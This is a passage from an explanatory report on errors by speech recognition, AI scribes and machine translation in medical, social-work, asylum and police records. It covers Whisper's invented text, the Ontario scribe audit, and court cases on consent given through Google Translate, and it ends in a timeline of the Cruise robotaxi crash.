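| False authority, such as a presenter's phrases or web links | 8% | A ball landing in a father's lap | "For more information, visit www.FEMA.gov" |

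"Harmful" here describes the content. No speaker suffered from these transcripts, because Koenecke and colleagues made them for a test.

Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, sex, race and education (1.8 against 1.1 per cent). They suspected that pauses were the cause. On average, 41 per cent of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15 per cent for a control speaker. In their statistical model, ten percentage points more time without speech raised the odds of invented text modestly, by about a tenth. But the control segments with invented text had no speech for only 16 per cent of their length on average, so long pauses can't have caused every error.

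Speech recognition systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable invented text on any of the 187 segments. The comparison is biased in their favor, because the researchers chose those segments because Whisper had failed on them, and another system might fail on different ones.

By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Chance could hardly explain the drop, since most of the segments had produced invented text twice in the spring. Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to a late November update to Whisper. They also reran 250 random segments and found one new invention, in which Whisper added the name "Dorothy Maxwell".

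### Why the count is low and the usual score hides the problem

The two-run method misses invented text that is identical in both runs or that replaces real words without making the transcript longer. Koenecke and colleagues also excluded text in other languages, which Whisper sometimes produced from English speech. One such passage repeated a phrase in Chinese and ended with the Chinese for "thanks for watching". The true rate in spring 2023 was therefore probably above 1.4 per cent.

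Developers usually judge speech recognition by a different measure, the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ words spoken

In an invented example, a patient speaks 1,000 words. Recogniser A makes 60 small slips of one word each and adds a 12-word sentence about a drug the patient has never taken, which gives an error rate of 7.2 per cent. Recogniser B makes 80 such slips and adds nothing, for a rate of 8 per cent. A buyer who looked only at the error rate would choose A. But readers can often work out the intended words when a recogniser writes "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", whereas they cannot tell from a well-formed sentence alone that it is false.

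Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, argue for reporting invented text separately. The team includes all five researchers from the earlier study and again used AphasiaBank, but with longer passages. People checked only a subset of the transcripts by hand and confirmed invented text in 56 of the 6,185 passages, so the rate is at least 0.9 per cent. People with aphasia were the speakers in 53 of those 56 passages. The five rival services, previously tested only on passages where Whisper had failed, this time transcribed the whole collection, and Mei and colleagues again found no invented text in their transcripts.

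The researchers also edited some recordings, for instance by adding seconds of silence. The edited recordings produced 85 inventions for speakers with aphasia and 65 for the control group, whose unedited recordings had produced only three confirmed inventions. This experiment is better evidence that silence is a cause than a comparison between people who pause a lot and people who don't.

The paper appeared in June 2026, but its transcripts date from October 2023, before the November update and the December retest that found only 12 failures. Neither study measures how often today's Whisper invents text.

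The 2023 system had an inference failure, because the recording contained a pause and the decoder produced words from it. There was also a checking failure, because both studies used methods that could serve as simple checks. Voice-activity detection, software that marks where somebody is speaking, could flag text that lines up with silence. Transcribing the recording a second time could flag text that changes between runs, but would double the computation.

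### From a transcript to a doctor's note

Invented text matters more once it enters a record that other people act on. In a 2024 Associated Press investigation of Whisper's use in hospitals, Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann found that Nabla, a company with a Whisper-based tool for doctors, had transcribed more than seven million medical visits, as Mei and colleagues recount. Over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used the tool. The Associated Press also reported that the tool deleted the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons.

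Deleting the audio protects patients' privacy, but it also removes the best evidence of what they said. In the tests, Whisper invented a claim that a speaker with a viral illness had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". If a line like that appeared in a patient's file, the doctor could check it only from memory or by asking the patient. Keeping the recording until the doctor has approved the note would make it available when it is most useful.

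Seven million is the number of visits in which the tool was used, not the number with errors. The 1 per cent in the tests is the share of audio segments that gained invented text, not the share of visits. If each of the 60 ten-second segments in a ten-minute visit had an independent 1 per cent chance of gaining invented text, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45 per cent. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because errors cluster, Whisper has changed and Nabla's patients are not the people in AphasiaBank. Schellmann also co-wrote both academic papers, so the investigation and the tests are not fully independent.

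Nabla's product is an AI scribe. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes such tools as recording, transcribing and summarising a meeting into a standard template. Even if the transcript is perfect, the summary can add a diagnosis or leave out a symptom, and checking for words that were never spoken would not reveal the omission.

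People disagree about how much this second stage changes. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, calls his council's tool a Dictaphone with a typewriter built in. He was speaking in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar published by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* quotes scholars who compare a scribe to another clinician in the room, who makes selections and brings in assumptions. Morgan's own description supports their comparison, because the tool he describes decides what counts as an action, which a typist does not do. He says it listens to an hour's supervision session and "comes out with actions".

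### Twenty scribes in Ontario

The most detailed public results on complete scribes come from Canada. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, set up a list of approved scribes that doctors and other health workers could buy. The list took effect in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the agency chose the scribes.

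Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each company ran them through its AI scribe and sent back the notes, which medical professionals compared with the recordings. All 20 products that won approval had made at least one error.

| Error | Products | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated information | 9 of 20 | A referral for therapy, blood tests, "no masses found" |
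| Wrong drug | 12 of 20 | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed |
| Key mental-health details missing in at least one test | 17 of 20 | Six of the 17 left out such details in both tests |

These errors occurred in testing and involved no patients. Each of the 20 products wrote a note for each of two recordings, making 40 notes in total. Mental-health details were missing from 23 notes (11 products omitted them once and six did so twice). Between nine and 18 notes contained fabrications. Two recordings are too few to show how often a scribe would fail in an ordinary doctor's office, but they do show that these failures were common among products that the province then approved.

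The line "no masses found" could do particular damage. A doctor who believed it would think that somebody had looked for a lump and found none, although the recording contained no such finding, and might put off an examination that the patient needed. Notes of physical examinations often contain such lines, so a language model that has learned what a note usually looks like could supply one without evidence. The source of the wrong drug names is harder to identify. The recogniser may have misheard a name, or the summariser may have swapped it for another, and only the intermediate transcripts would show which.

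The errors had little effect on who won approval, because of how Supply Ontario scored the bids.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| All criteria | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A bidder needed 371 points in total, and no single criterion had a minimum score. A company could score zero for accuracy, system security and controls against bias and still reach 437 points. The Auditor General recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score. Supply Ontario accepted the minimum but rejected the extra weight, saying its mandatory requirements already covered the matter.

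The tests may even have made the products look better than they are. Companies produced the notes on their own premises, with no live demonstration. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General points out that they could have processed the recordings several times. If the output varied between attempts, as it did in Whisper's two runs, a company could have submitted its best one.

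Critics of the report have raised two objections. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), says that the evaluation took place several years ago and that newer and better systems have appeared since. That timing is hard to reconcile with an arrangement that began in April 2025. Participants in a policy discussion at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) say more cautiously that the findings apply to tools in use through the summer of 2025. Either way, the results don't show what the same companies' products do now. The second objection is about emphasis. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), doctors who use scribes write that the invented text drew the headlines, but that the agency's reliance on companies' unverified claims was the more significant finding. The two objections are compatible, since independent testing would also have produced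 better evidence about accuracy.

The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the scribes did not require them to confirm that they had. Canadian Healthcare Technology reports that the Auditor General, Shelley Spence, asked her own doctor to look at the transcript after using a scribe.

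By contrast, England's National Health Service told hospitals and doctors in April 2025 to use only AI scribes that had been assessed for safety and registered as medical devices, according to the Auditor General of Ontario.

### An invented warning in social work

Evidence from real records comes from British social work. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, published *Scribe and Prejudice*. It draws on 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, conducted from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on adult social care law. Most interviewees were social workers. The rest included managers who buy speech recognition tools and experts who develop or evaluate them.

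*Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, quotes a social worker who said a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had "at no point" talked about it. The social worker checked the tool's output and found the error. It would have been essential to record the warning if it were true. But if the false warning had stayed in the file, it could have affected how other professionals saw the client and what they decided, perhaps for years.

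The source of the warning is unclear from the interview. The recogniser may have added words, or the summariser may have overinterpreted a remark about feeling low. Either would be an inference failure, but a better recogniser would prevent only the first.

The case BASW quotes is closer to a near miss than to a known injury, because the social worker checked the text and noticed the error. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026), an article by one of the Institute's own staff, also describes the inaccuracies in the study as ones that social workers had caught. Some accounts have made the harm sound more complete than it was. CARE (2026), a charity, says that erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation "have been reported in official records".

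In interviews, social workers can only report errors that somebody noticed. An invented sentence that gets through looks like any other sentence in the file, and the person it describes may not read it for many years, if ever. The study shows that such errors occur in real work, but not how often, and a lack of reported injuries would not be reassuring.

Even so, the tools are spreading quickly. CARE, citing the Institute's research, says that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care and that 98 per cent of general practitioners have access to it through one supplier. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Institute considers current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

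### The film in the police report

An AI-written record can also include words spoken by someone who had no part in the events. According to press reports, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing software that drafts reports from officers' body camera audio. One draft reportedly stated that an officer had turned into a frog; the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

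Here the recogniser apparently transcribed the audio correctly. The first problem was an input failure, because the recording mixed the film with the conversation and the software had no view of the television. An inference failure followed, since a system that drafts police reports should not treat an officer turning into a frog as fact. Voice-activity detection, which would catch many of Whisper's inventions, would not have helped, because the film's dialogue was real speech. The software would have needed some way to distinguish the film from the people in the room, or to ask the officer where the words came from.

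The draft did no known harm, partly because nobody could believe it. A line from a crime drama would be far more dangerous, because an officer reading the draft a few hours later might not remember whether a suspect or an actor had said it.

The University of York's *Automatic transcripts* summarises tests of speech recognition on police interviews, in which the software made more errors, and more problematic ones, for speakers with non-standard accents. As with aphasia, the people whose speech the software recognises least accurately are the most likely to have false statements attributed to them.

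### Time saved and time spent checking

Social workers have good reasons to want these tools. Most interviewees in the Ada Lovelace study agreed that the tools saved time. Oliver Bruff, who worked on the study, told the CELCIS webinar that some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some were working normal hours for the first time in years. Others said they could look at a family instead of a laptop during a visit. One used the time she gained to ask the children in her care about their day at school.

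Morgan reported the largest time saving. Staff in his council's pilot, in a team that protects vulnerable adults, saved up to nine hours a week on average on administrative work. The council has trained 1,100 staff and has about 300 regular users, who must edit every note before it goes into the official system. The nine-hour figure comes from staff reports and the council's own data. Morgan mentioned no comparison group, and the team had many vacancies at the time. Once the tool has been in full use for a year, he plans to repeat an earlier survey of how staff spend their working week.

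Politicians have claimed more than such evidence supports. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* quotes Keir Starmer, as prime minister, saying that AI tools could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork". Only the best individual experiences in the interviews match that claim.

The time saved also depends on how carefully people check. According to CASCAIDr's summary, social workers spent anywhere from a few minutes to an hour checking. If a note takes an hour to write by hand, a social worker who skims the draft for five minutes saves 55 minutes, and one who spends an hour comparing it with the recording saves nothing. Reports of time saved are therefore hard to interpret unless they also include how much checking people did and how many errors remained.

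Researchers at the University of Oxford say there is limited evidence on how AI scribes affect the safety and quality of care. They plan to observe general practices using the scribes and to compare the scribes' notes with those that doctors write themselves.

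## Machine translation errors in asylum, medical and legal settings

Translation software can receive a sentence correctly and still change its meaning. The translation often reads well, and the people who rely on it usually know only one of the two languages. The false belief is that the translation means the same as the original. These cases pass the working test because the translation would have been harmless and useful if that belief had been true.

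### How a fluent sentence gets the wrong meaning

Most translation software now uses neural networks that learn from sentences people have already translated. It writes its output piece by piece, much as Whisper writes a transcript, but works from a sentence instead of a sound. Bayes' theorem separates the two things that a good translation has to do:

P(translation | source) ∝ P(source | translation) × P(translation)

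The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how well a candidate translation accounts for the original sentence, and the second is how natural the candidate is in the target language. The software doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but the formula shows why a translation can be fluent and wrong. The software can learn natural English from an enormous supply of English text, whatever language it translates from. It needs Pashto text to learn what Pashto sentences mean, and far less of that exists online, according to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023).

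For example, in Dari, another Afghan language, "raftam" means "I went" and "raftim" means "we went". Speakers can leave out the pronoun, and the two verbs differ by one letter in Dari script. Suppose two systems translate "raftam" after learning from English text in which "we went" is twice as common as "I went". The figures for fit below are invented.

| System | Fit of "I went" | Fit of "We went" | Probability of "I went" |
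|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plenty of Dari | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 2 × 0.02) = 96% |
| Trained on little Dari | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 2 × 0.40) = 38% |

Both systems write perfect English, but the second will usually choose the wrong pronoun.

Sometimes the original sentence lacks information that the translation needs. The Dari word "u" means either "he" or "she", and an English translation normally has to pick one. Software can also translate names as ordinary words, so a man from Belo Horizonte in Brazil might seem to come from a "beautiful horizon". Idioms and dialects also cause errors. A translator quoted by Rest of World found that the tools he tested could not handle military ranks or some Dari dialect words for relatives. Ranks can be vital to the claim of an Afghan who served alongside American forces.

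Some systems also translate through English when they have too few examples of direct translation between two other languages. Arabic and Hebrew both mark whether "you" refers to a man or a woman, but English does not, so translating between them through English can lose that information.

### From "hold" to "keep taking"

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested Google Translate on the instructions that patients take home from an American emergency department. One of the sentences tested shows how mistranslating an ordinary word can be dangerous.

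1. A clinician wrote that the patient should "hold the kidney medicine" until speaking to a kidney doctor. In hospital English, to hold a medicine is to stop it for the time being.
2. Google Translate turned the sentence into Chinese. Elsewhere in English, "hold" usually means to keep something.
3. A bilingual translator put the Chinese back into English, and it read, "Keep taking kidney medicine until you talk to your kidney doctor."
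4. A patient who followed the Chinese version would go on taking a drug that the clinician wanted to stop.

The clinicians who rated the error judged it potentially life-threatening. The false belief was that "hold" meant "keep taking". This is a knowledge failure if the system had never learned the medical sense of the word, and an inference failure if it had learned that sense but used the other. The rest of the sentence did little to clarify the meaning, since a patient can either stop or continue a medicine until an appointment. The clinician could have removed the ambiguity by writing "stop taking".

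### "I" and "we" in an Afghan asylum claim

In 2020, Uma Mirkhail looked into why a US court had refused asylum to a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan. Mirkhail works for Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators for migrants and asylum seekers. According to Rest of World, the judge rejected the claim because the woman had told her interviewers that she went through one event alone, while her written statement seemed to mention other people with her. Mirkhail went over the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

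Becker (2026) explains in *Deportation by Language* that a wrong pronoun can seriously damage an asylum claim because asylum seekers often have no evidence except their own word. A judge who doesn't know about the translation error will think the applicant has changed her story.

Several published accounts seem to describe this case, but they differ.

| Account | Language | Date of the case | Other details |
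|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of World | Pashto | 2020 | Names Mirkhail as the translator who found the error |
| PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023) | Dari | "Recent" in May 2023 | Comes from a translator whose identity the programme concealed |
| Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* | Pashto and Dari, discussed together | "The past year" | Mentions at least one rejected claim, but no pronouns |
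| Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* | Not given | Not given | The tool changed every "I" to "we" |

There may have been two similar cases, or somebody may have mixed up the details of one. Three of the four accounts come from Respond or its translators, and PBS News Hour does not say whether its unnamed translator works there too. All four omit the applicant's name, the tool's name and the original sentence. It is also unclear who ran the tool. Respond blames the government's use of machine translation in general terms, but Rest of World does not say whether an official, a lawyer or the woman herself used it. The account is plausible and specific, but a court file would be much stronger evidence.

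If the statement was in Dari, the system may have misread a verb ending, as in the example above. If it was in Pashto, the system may have confused two words with the same spelling. Pashto uses "mā" for "I" with many past-tense verbs, but the Dari word spelled the same way means "we". A tool trained on much more Persian or Dari than Pashto might translate the Pashto word as "we". Nobody can test either explanation without the original sentence.

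### A father who became a boss, and a form full of errors

Respond describes a second asylum claim, in which a survivor of domestic violence said that "mi jefe" had abused them. The Spanish phrase literally means "my boss", but some speakers use it for their father. The translation gave the literal meaning, so the abuser seemed to be an employer. Respond reports that the person was at first denied asylum and won after human translators became involved. As in the Afghan case, this account comes from an organisation that supplies human translators and opposes using machines for this work. Its translators know the cases best, but they have a stake in how people judge machine translation.

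In the third case, Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, interviewed the applicant, a man it calls Carlos who had fled gang activity in Brazil. He spoke Portuguese, could not read or write, and spent six months in immigration detention, where he could not communicate with officials or other detainees. To fill in his asylum form, he spoke into a tablet and an app translated his words.

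Samara Zuza, a translator with Respond who later worked on his case, said the form sent to the court had the wrong names for his city and state and had sentences the wrong way round. She believes these errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention. Her view is an inference, because Context does not quote the decisions that kept him there. He was free in May 2020, after they had started working together, and in 2023 he was living in Massachusetts and applying for US residency.

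Carlos's form also passed through two systems, a speech recogniser and a translator. The recogniser may have transcribed the name of his city incorrectly, which a better translator would not have fixed, or the translator may have altered a correctly transcribed name. Carlos could not read, so he could not check the Portuguese transcript either.

Context relays an estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40 per cent of the Afghan asylum cases one translator had worked on. In Rest of World, Muhammed Yaseen, of Respond's Afghan team, predicted that at least 40 per cent of decisions on refugees' applications would be incorrect if people relied on machines. These may be two versions of the same remark. Neither figure comes from a published count of cases, and a case can have translation problems without being wrongly decided.

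### Government use and policy

Nobody outside government seems to know how much American immigration officials rely on machine translation. A 2019 ProPublica investigation, cited by both Context and Rest of World, found that officials had instructions to use Google Translate when vetting applicants' social media. Rest of World also reports that large translation companies with federal immigration contracts advertise machine translation, but each agency decides whether to use it. In 2023, a policy director at Respond told PBS News Hour that the group had received reports of mistranslated Haitian Creole in CBP One, an app the government used at the border.

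Applicants and their lawyers also use the tools, and policy changes have given them more reason to. From 13 September 2023, people applying for asylum outside deportation proceedings had to bring their own interpreter to the interview, according to Fronteras Desk's *Asylum seekers must now provide their own interpreters. Advocates say that's impossible* (2024). In March 2025, President Trump declared English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order that required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. Agencies may still offer translations. Browning (2026) warns that immigration lawyers who don't check AI translations can damage asylum claims, visa applications and deportation cases.

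A Belgian project tested a more limited use. *MaTIAS* (De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tool that sends translated notices to asylum seekers in seven reception centres. A mistranslated notice might cause someone to miss an appointment, but it doesn't become part of their testimony. Even for this purpose, quality varied considerably between languages, and the researchers judged the translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, too poor to use. The result dates from June 2026, so good translation is still lacking for some refugee languages.

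### Hospital discharge instructions

Medical researchers have measured translation errors more systematically. Hospitals often have telephone interpreters but no quick way to translate one patient's written instructions, so some clinicians use Google Translate.

Khoong and colleagues ran 100 sets of instructions (647 sentences) through Google Translate, and bilingual translators translated the results back into English. Two clinicians then judged whether each sentence had kept its meaning and whether any error could cause clinically significant harm, and a third settled disagreements. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues instead had 20 native speakers from outside health care read translations of 20 common instructions and explain them in English.

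| Language | Accurate (Khoong) | Potentially harmful (Khoong) | Accurate (Taira) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92% | 2% | 94% |
| Tagalog | – | – | 90% |
| Korean | – | – | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 81% | 8% | 81.7% |
| Vietnamese | – | – | 77.5% |
| Farsi | – | – | 67.5% |
| Armenian | – | – | 55% |

The two studies agree closely on Spanish and Chinese, although one relied on professionals and the other on volunteers. The figures for the other languages are less precise. Only two people rated the Armenian translations, and the true accuracy could be between 38 and 71 per cent. Taira and colleagues scored the severity of errors but did not report what share could cause harm. Their overall result is 330 accurate translations out of 400, but the rows of their table add up to 310 out of 380. One Tagalog speaker's 20 ratings are apparently missing from the table.

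The error rate per sentence understates the risk to each patient, because each patient takes home several sentences. If the potentially harmful errors Khoong found were spread randomly among patients who each received six or seven sentences, about 14 in 100 Spanish speakers and 41 in 100 Chinese speakers would receive at least one. The sample included extra instructions about changes to medicines, so ordinary instructions might contain fewer of these errors.

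The University of California's announcement of the study understated how often the errors could cause harm. It reports that 2 per cent of inaccurate translations in Spanish and 8 per cent in Chinese could cause harm (Kurtzman, 2019), but those figures are shares of all sentences. Among the inaccurate translations, 28 per cent in Spanish and 40 per cent in Chinese were potentially harmful.

English sentences with spelling or grammar errors had about 2.6 times the odds of an inaccurate translation. One clinician typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and the software translated the word for the patient as "stain". An English reader would have spotted this input error at once.

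Plausible mistranslations can be more dangerous than strange ones. In Taira's study, an instruction about ibuprofen became, in Armenian, advice to take an anti-tank missile for pain. No patient could follow that advice, and most would ask what it meant. A Chinese translation replaced Coumadin, a blood thinner, with soybean, so a patient told to stop taking the drug might stop eating soybeans and keep taking the pills. A patient who reads the mistranslation "Keep taking kidney medicine" has no reason to question it.

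Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions. Both translated at least 90 per cent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, a clear improvement for Chinese since 2019, but were less accurate in Russian. ChatGPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may well do better, but their accuracy in Spanish would still be weak evidence of their accuracy in Armenian or Tigrinya.

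A 2024 US regulation under the Affordable Care Act requires health services that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Discharge instructions about medicines would clearly qualify. The requirement covers health care, not immigration courts or the police. It took effect in July 2024, and Trump's 2025 order on English did not repeal it, because the requirement rests on a separate law.

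### The "good morning" arrest

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption wishing people good morning. Facebook translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him.

Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, reports that a police spokeswoman confirmed the man's arrest on suspicion of incitement. The police released him shortly afterwards, having realised their mistake while questioning him. The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, but the police would neither confirm nor deny the newspaper's account, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates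 ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’* quotes Facebook's statement that "our translation systems made an error". Because of this admission, the mistranslation is better established than the one in any of the asylum cases.

Facebook does not seem to have explained the error. Commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, offered several theories. The caption was one colloquial word, "yusabbihhum", which means roughly "may He give them a good morning". The software might have mistaken it for a word meaning "slaughter them", which differs by one letter, or for another that can mean "hurt them". Or it might have chosen a rare dictionary sense of the same verb, "to attack in the morning", which one commenter who knew Arabic had never come across. All three theories describe inference failures, the first two involving a misread word and the third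 a badly chosen meaning. The greeting may also have been scarce in the training text, because people say it more often than they write it in formal Arabic.

The photograph then seemed to the police to support the mistranslation, because attackers had used bulldozers before. But a picture of a man drinking coffee at his workplace fits "good morning" at least as well, and any Arabic speaker could have corrected the translation in seconds. The software made the first error, but officers made the arrest based on one translated word without having an Arabic speaker check it.

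### Consent to a search through Google Translate

On 21 September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed his questions into Google Translate on a laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. Wolting asked to search the car, took the reply as a yes, and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

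Police in the United States can search a car without a warrant if the driver clearly and voluntarily agrees. In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether Cruz-Zamora had understood the question. The officer, Wolting, testified that he had typed "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?". Google Translate turned the first version into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?". "Buscar" means to search for something, and the Spanish translated back into English as "Can I find the car".

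The patrol car recording captured Cruz-Zamora's answers and the sound of typing, but nobody had recorded the text on the screen. Just before the supposed consent, he said he did not understand. Wolting typed something else, and he answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times when he said he had not understood a question. The court held that the government had not proved clear consent.

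The government also argued that Wolting had relied on the translation in good faith, because a person who speaks no Spanish can't check a translation from either Google or a live interpreter. The court accepted that an officer might reasonably use the software to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal, particularly when more reliable translation was available. It excluded the drugs from evidence, so relying on the translation harmed the prosecution's case as well as the driver's right to refuse the search.

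Other courts have ruled differently on different facts. In an earlier Texas case that the Kansas court discussed, an officer also used the word "buscar", but he had asked in English too, and the driver opened the boot. The court in that case upheld the search. Casemine's *Digital Translation and Consent Searches* describes *United States v. Ceja-Torres*, a July 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court approved a Kentucky trooper's use of Google Translate to obtain consent. So American law has no general ban on such translations, and Cruz-Zamora's case depended heavily on his visible confusion.

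A Pennsylvania case shows that even a judge may be unable to assess a machine translation. *Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent* reproduces part of *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), in which the software had used the verb "registrar" in translating an officer's request to search a car. The court refused to assume that this meant "to search", because the government had offered no evidence that it did. "Registrar" is a normal Spanish verb for searching a car, and a better choice than "buscar". The court had a stronger objection to the rest of the sentence, which had apparently turned the officer's question into a statement that he would like to search. A driver who hears a statement may not realise that she can refuse the search. The court found no valid consent but upheld the search on another legal ground.

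### Why neither side can see the error

Usually, neither the person who knows what the original means nor the person who reads the translation can read both texts. The Afghan woman could have corrected "we" at once if she had been able to read the English. Her judge could not have found the error by reading the English statement, however carefully, because the English was fluent.

In conversation, people have a chance to notice confusion, as when Cruz-Zamora repeatedly said "I don't understand." A mistranslated written statement has no such warning signs, and months may pass before anyone compares it with what the applicant said aloud.

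Translating the result back into the first language is a quick check that doesn't require a second speaker. It would have shown Wolting "Can I find the car". But it can miss errors. If the software translates an ambiguous word with one that is ambiguous in a different way, translating back may restore the original word and hide the problem. Mistakes in the source text can also go unnoticed, since "low back stain" would come back as "low back stain". The check can also make a correct translation look wrong by introducing an error of its own.

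People can avoid translating standard questions on the spot. The Pennsylvania court recommended having drivers sign a consent form prepared in advance by a competent translator. Taira and colleagues likewise recommend professionally translated leaflets for common illnesses. For instructions to one patient, they advise giving the English text, having an interpreter explain it aloud and asking the patient to repeat what it means, because even a fluent translation can't show whether the patient has understood.

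### Machine translation or no interpreter

Professional interpreters would have been better in nearly all these cases, but often none are available. Becker describes Indigenous people from Mexico and Central and South America waiting months in detention for an interpreter, and officials pressing others to continue in Spanish, which they barely speak. In immigration court records from 2000 to mid-2025, 83 per cent of recorded speakers of K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, and 87 per cent of recorded Q'eqchi' speakers lost their asylum cases, compared with 74 per cent of Spanish speakers and 58 per cent of all asylum seekers.

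These figures don't isolate the effect of language, because the groups also differ in where they come from and which judges hear their cases. Speakers of Mam, another Mayan language, lost only 50 per cent of their cases, and Becker attributes this to the large number who appear before San Francisco's unusually favourable court. But going without translation also harms asylum seekers. The ACLU of Florida reports that they must complete the application entirely in English, and that immigration judges have ordered people's return simply because they could not fill it in. Carlos's form was full of errors, but he might not have been able to complete one without the app.

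Human help is not always reliable either. *Google Translate for ED Discharge Instructions ‘Not Ready for Prime Time’* (2021) recounts that Taira once heard a clinician tell a patient about a liver problem, which a relative interpreted as a kidney problem. Khoong told Kurtzman that Google Translate was "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all". Khoong and colleagues would let clinicians use the software alongside the English instructions and a warning, while Taira and colleagues would not rely on it for patient instructions. Khoong and Taira disagree less than this suggests, because Khoong tested only Spanish and Chinese, and the results that most alarmed Taira were for Armenian and Farsi.

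Machine translation is easiest to justify when the reader can ask again and a mistake is easy to undo, as with a question about where a driver is going. It is much harder to justify for an asylum statement, which officials may later compare word for word with an interview. If an applicant has no other way to meet a deadline, an imperfect translation may be better than a blank form. Sending the original with it, or keeping a recording if the applicant can't write, would at least let a human translator find an error such as a wrong "we" before the judge decides.

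## The Cruise robotaxi that misread a collision and dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors owned. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for a twentieth of a second, and then drove on for about 20 feet (six metres) with her underneath.

This crash is better documented than most accidents involving AI. Cruise commissioned two investigations and gave them to its regulators (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's video and sensor data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company knew and whom it told. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged their timelines and criticised the car's design. He advises readers to assume that both investigations show Cruise in the best possible light.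 Large redactions in the public copy of Exponent's work also hide much of how the software made its decisions.

### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light with a Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Time zero in this table is the moment the robotaxi hit her.

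| Seconds | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic ahead of her | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
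| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders it to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
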